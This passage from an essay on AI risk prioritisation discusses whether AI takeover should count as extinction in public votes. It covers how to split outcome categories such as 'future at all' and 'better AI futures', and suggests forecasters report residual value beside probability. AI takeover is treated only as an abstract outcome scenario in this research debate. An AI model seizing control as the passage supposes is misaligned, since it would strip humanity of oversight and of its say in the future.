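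The critic who appealed to shared values also argued that we have obligations to past and future people, and no right to trade away our descendants' influence. That is a serious reason to delay AI, but by relying on it the critic concedes Barnett's point that the case for delay isn't purely utilitarian.

### Splitting the category

After Kiely's complaint, Tremlett considered changing the debate's definition so that a takeover by unconscious AIs counted as extinction but a takeover by morally valuable AIs did not. Cotton-Barratt objected that people who disagree about value would then disagree about what counts as extinction. He also asked how to classify a takeover in which a small part of the AI system had a little moral value.

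Cotton-Barratt suggested instead putting two of MacAskill's four kinds of work, "future at all" and "more human futures", on one side, and "better human futures" and "better AI futures" on the other. Preventing extinction and preventing takeover would then be on the same side, so people could vote without deciding whether takeover is extinction. Kiely's and Cotton-Barratt's votes might well have been closer under this grouping.

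This is a better question for a public vote, but it groups takeover with extinction again. Someone who thinks takeover would leave 45 may care a great deal about whether there is a future but very little about whether it is human, and couldn't express that view. John proposed asking whether to ensure that humans have final control over AI or that they use it well. That question isolates control but omits asteroids and AI-controlled futures, and John admitted it was far from perfect.

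MacAskill himself suggested simply saying which of the four kinds has the highest priority. Readers can understand this without a theory of value, and it separates takeover from extinction. But it still groups RESERVE TAKEOVER and CRUEL TAKEOVER together as AI-controlled futures. We could keep dividing the categories, but we would still need to estimate how good or bad each outcome is.

Forecasters could provide that estimate by giving residual value alongside probability. A forecaster might report a 10% chance of takeover, a value of 50 without it and a residual value between −20 and 10. The expected loss is then between 4 and 7. If the same forecaster gives total extinction a 1% chance and a residual value of zero, its expected loss is 0.5. Takeover has the larger expected loss across the whole range, so a funder who accepts the probabilities can stop arguing about residual value and compare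 the cost of reducing each risk. If the range ran up to 48, the expected loss from takeover could be as low as 0.2, which is less than the loss from extinction, so residual value would be worth arguing about.

The drawback is that residual values depend on moral views as well as predictions. Forecasters can reduce this problem by also reporting whether they expect humans to survive, whether they expect the AIs to be conscious and whether they expect them to create much suffering. Readers could then apply their own moral views. This would take more effort than giving a single p(doom), and many of the answers would be little better than guesses, but the single figure already depends on the same guesses, which readers can't see.
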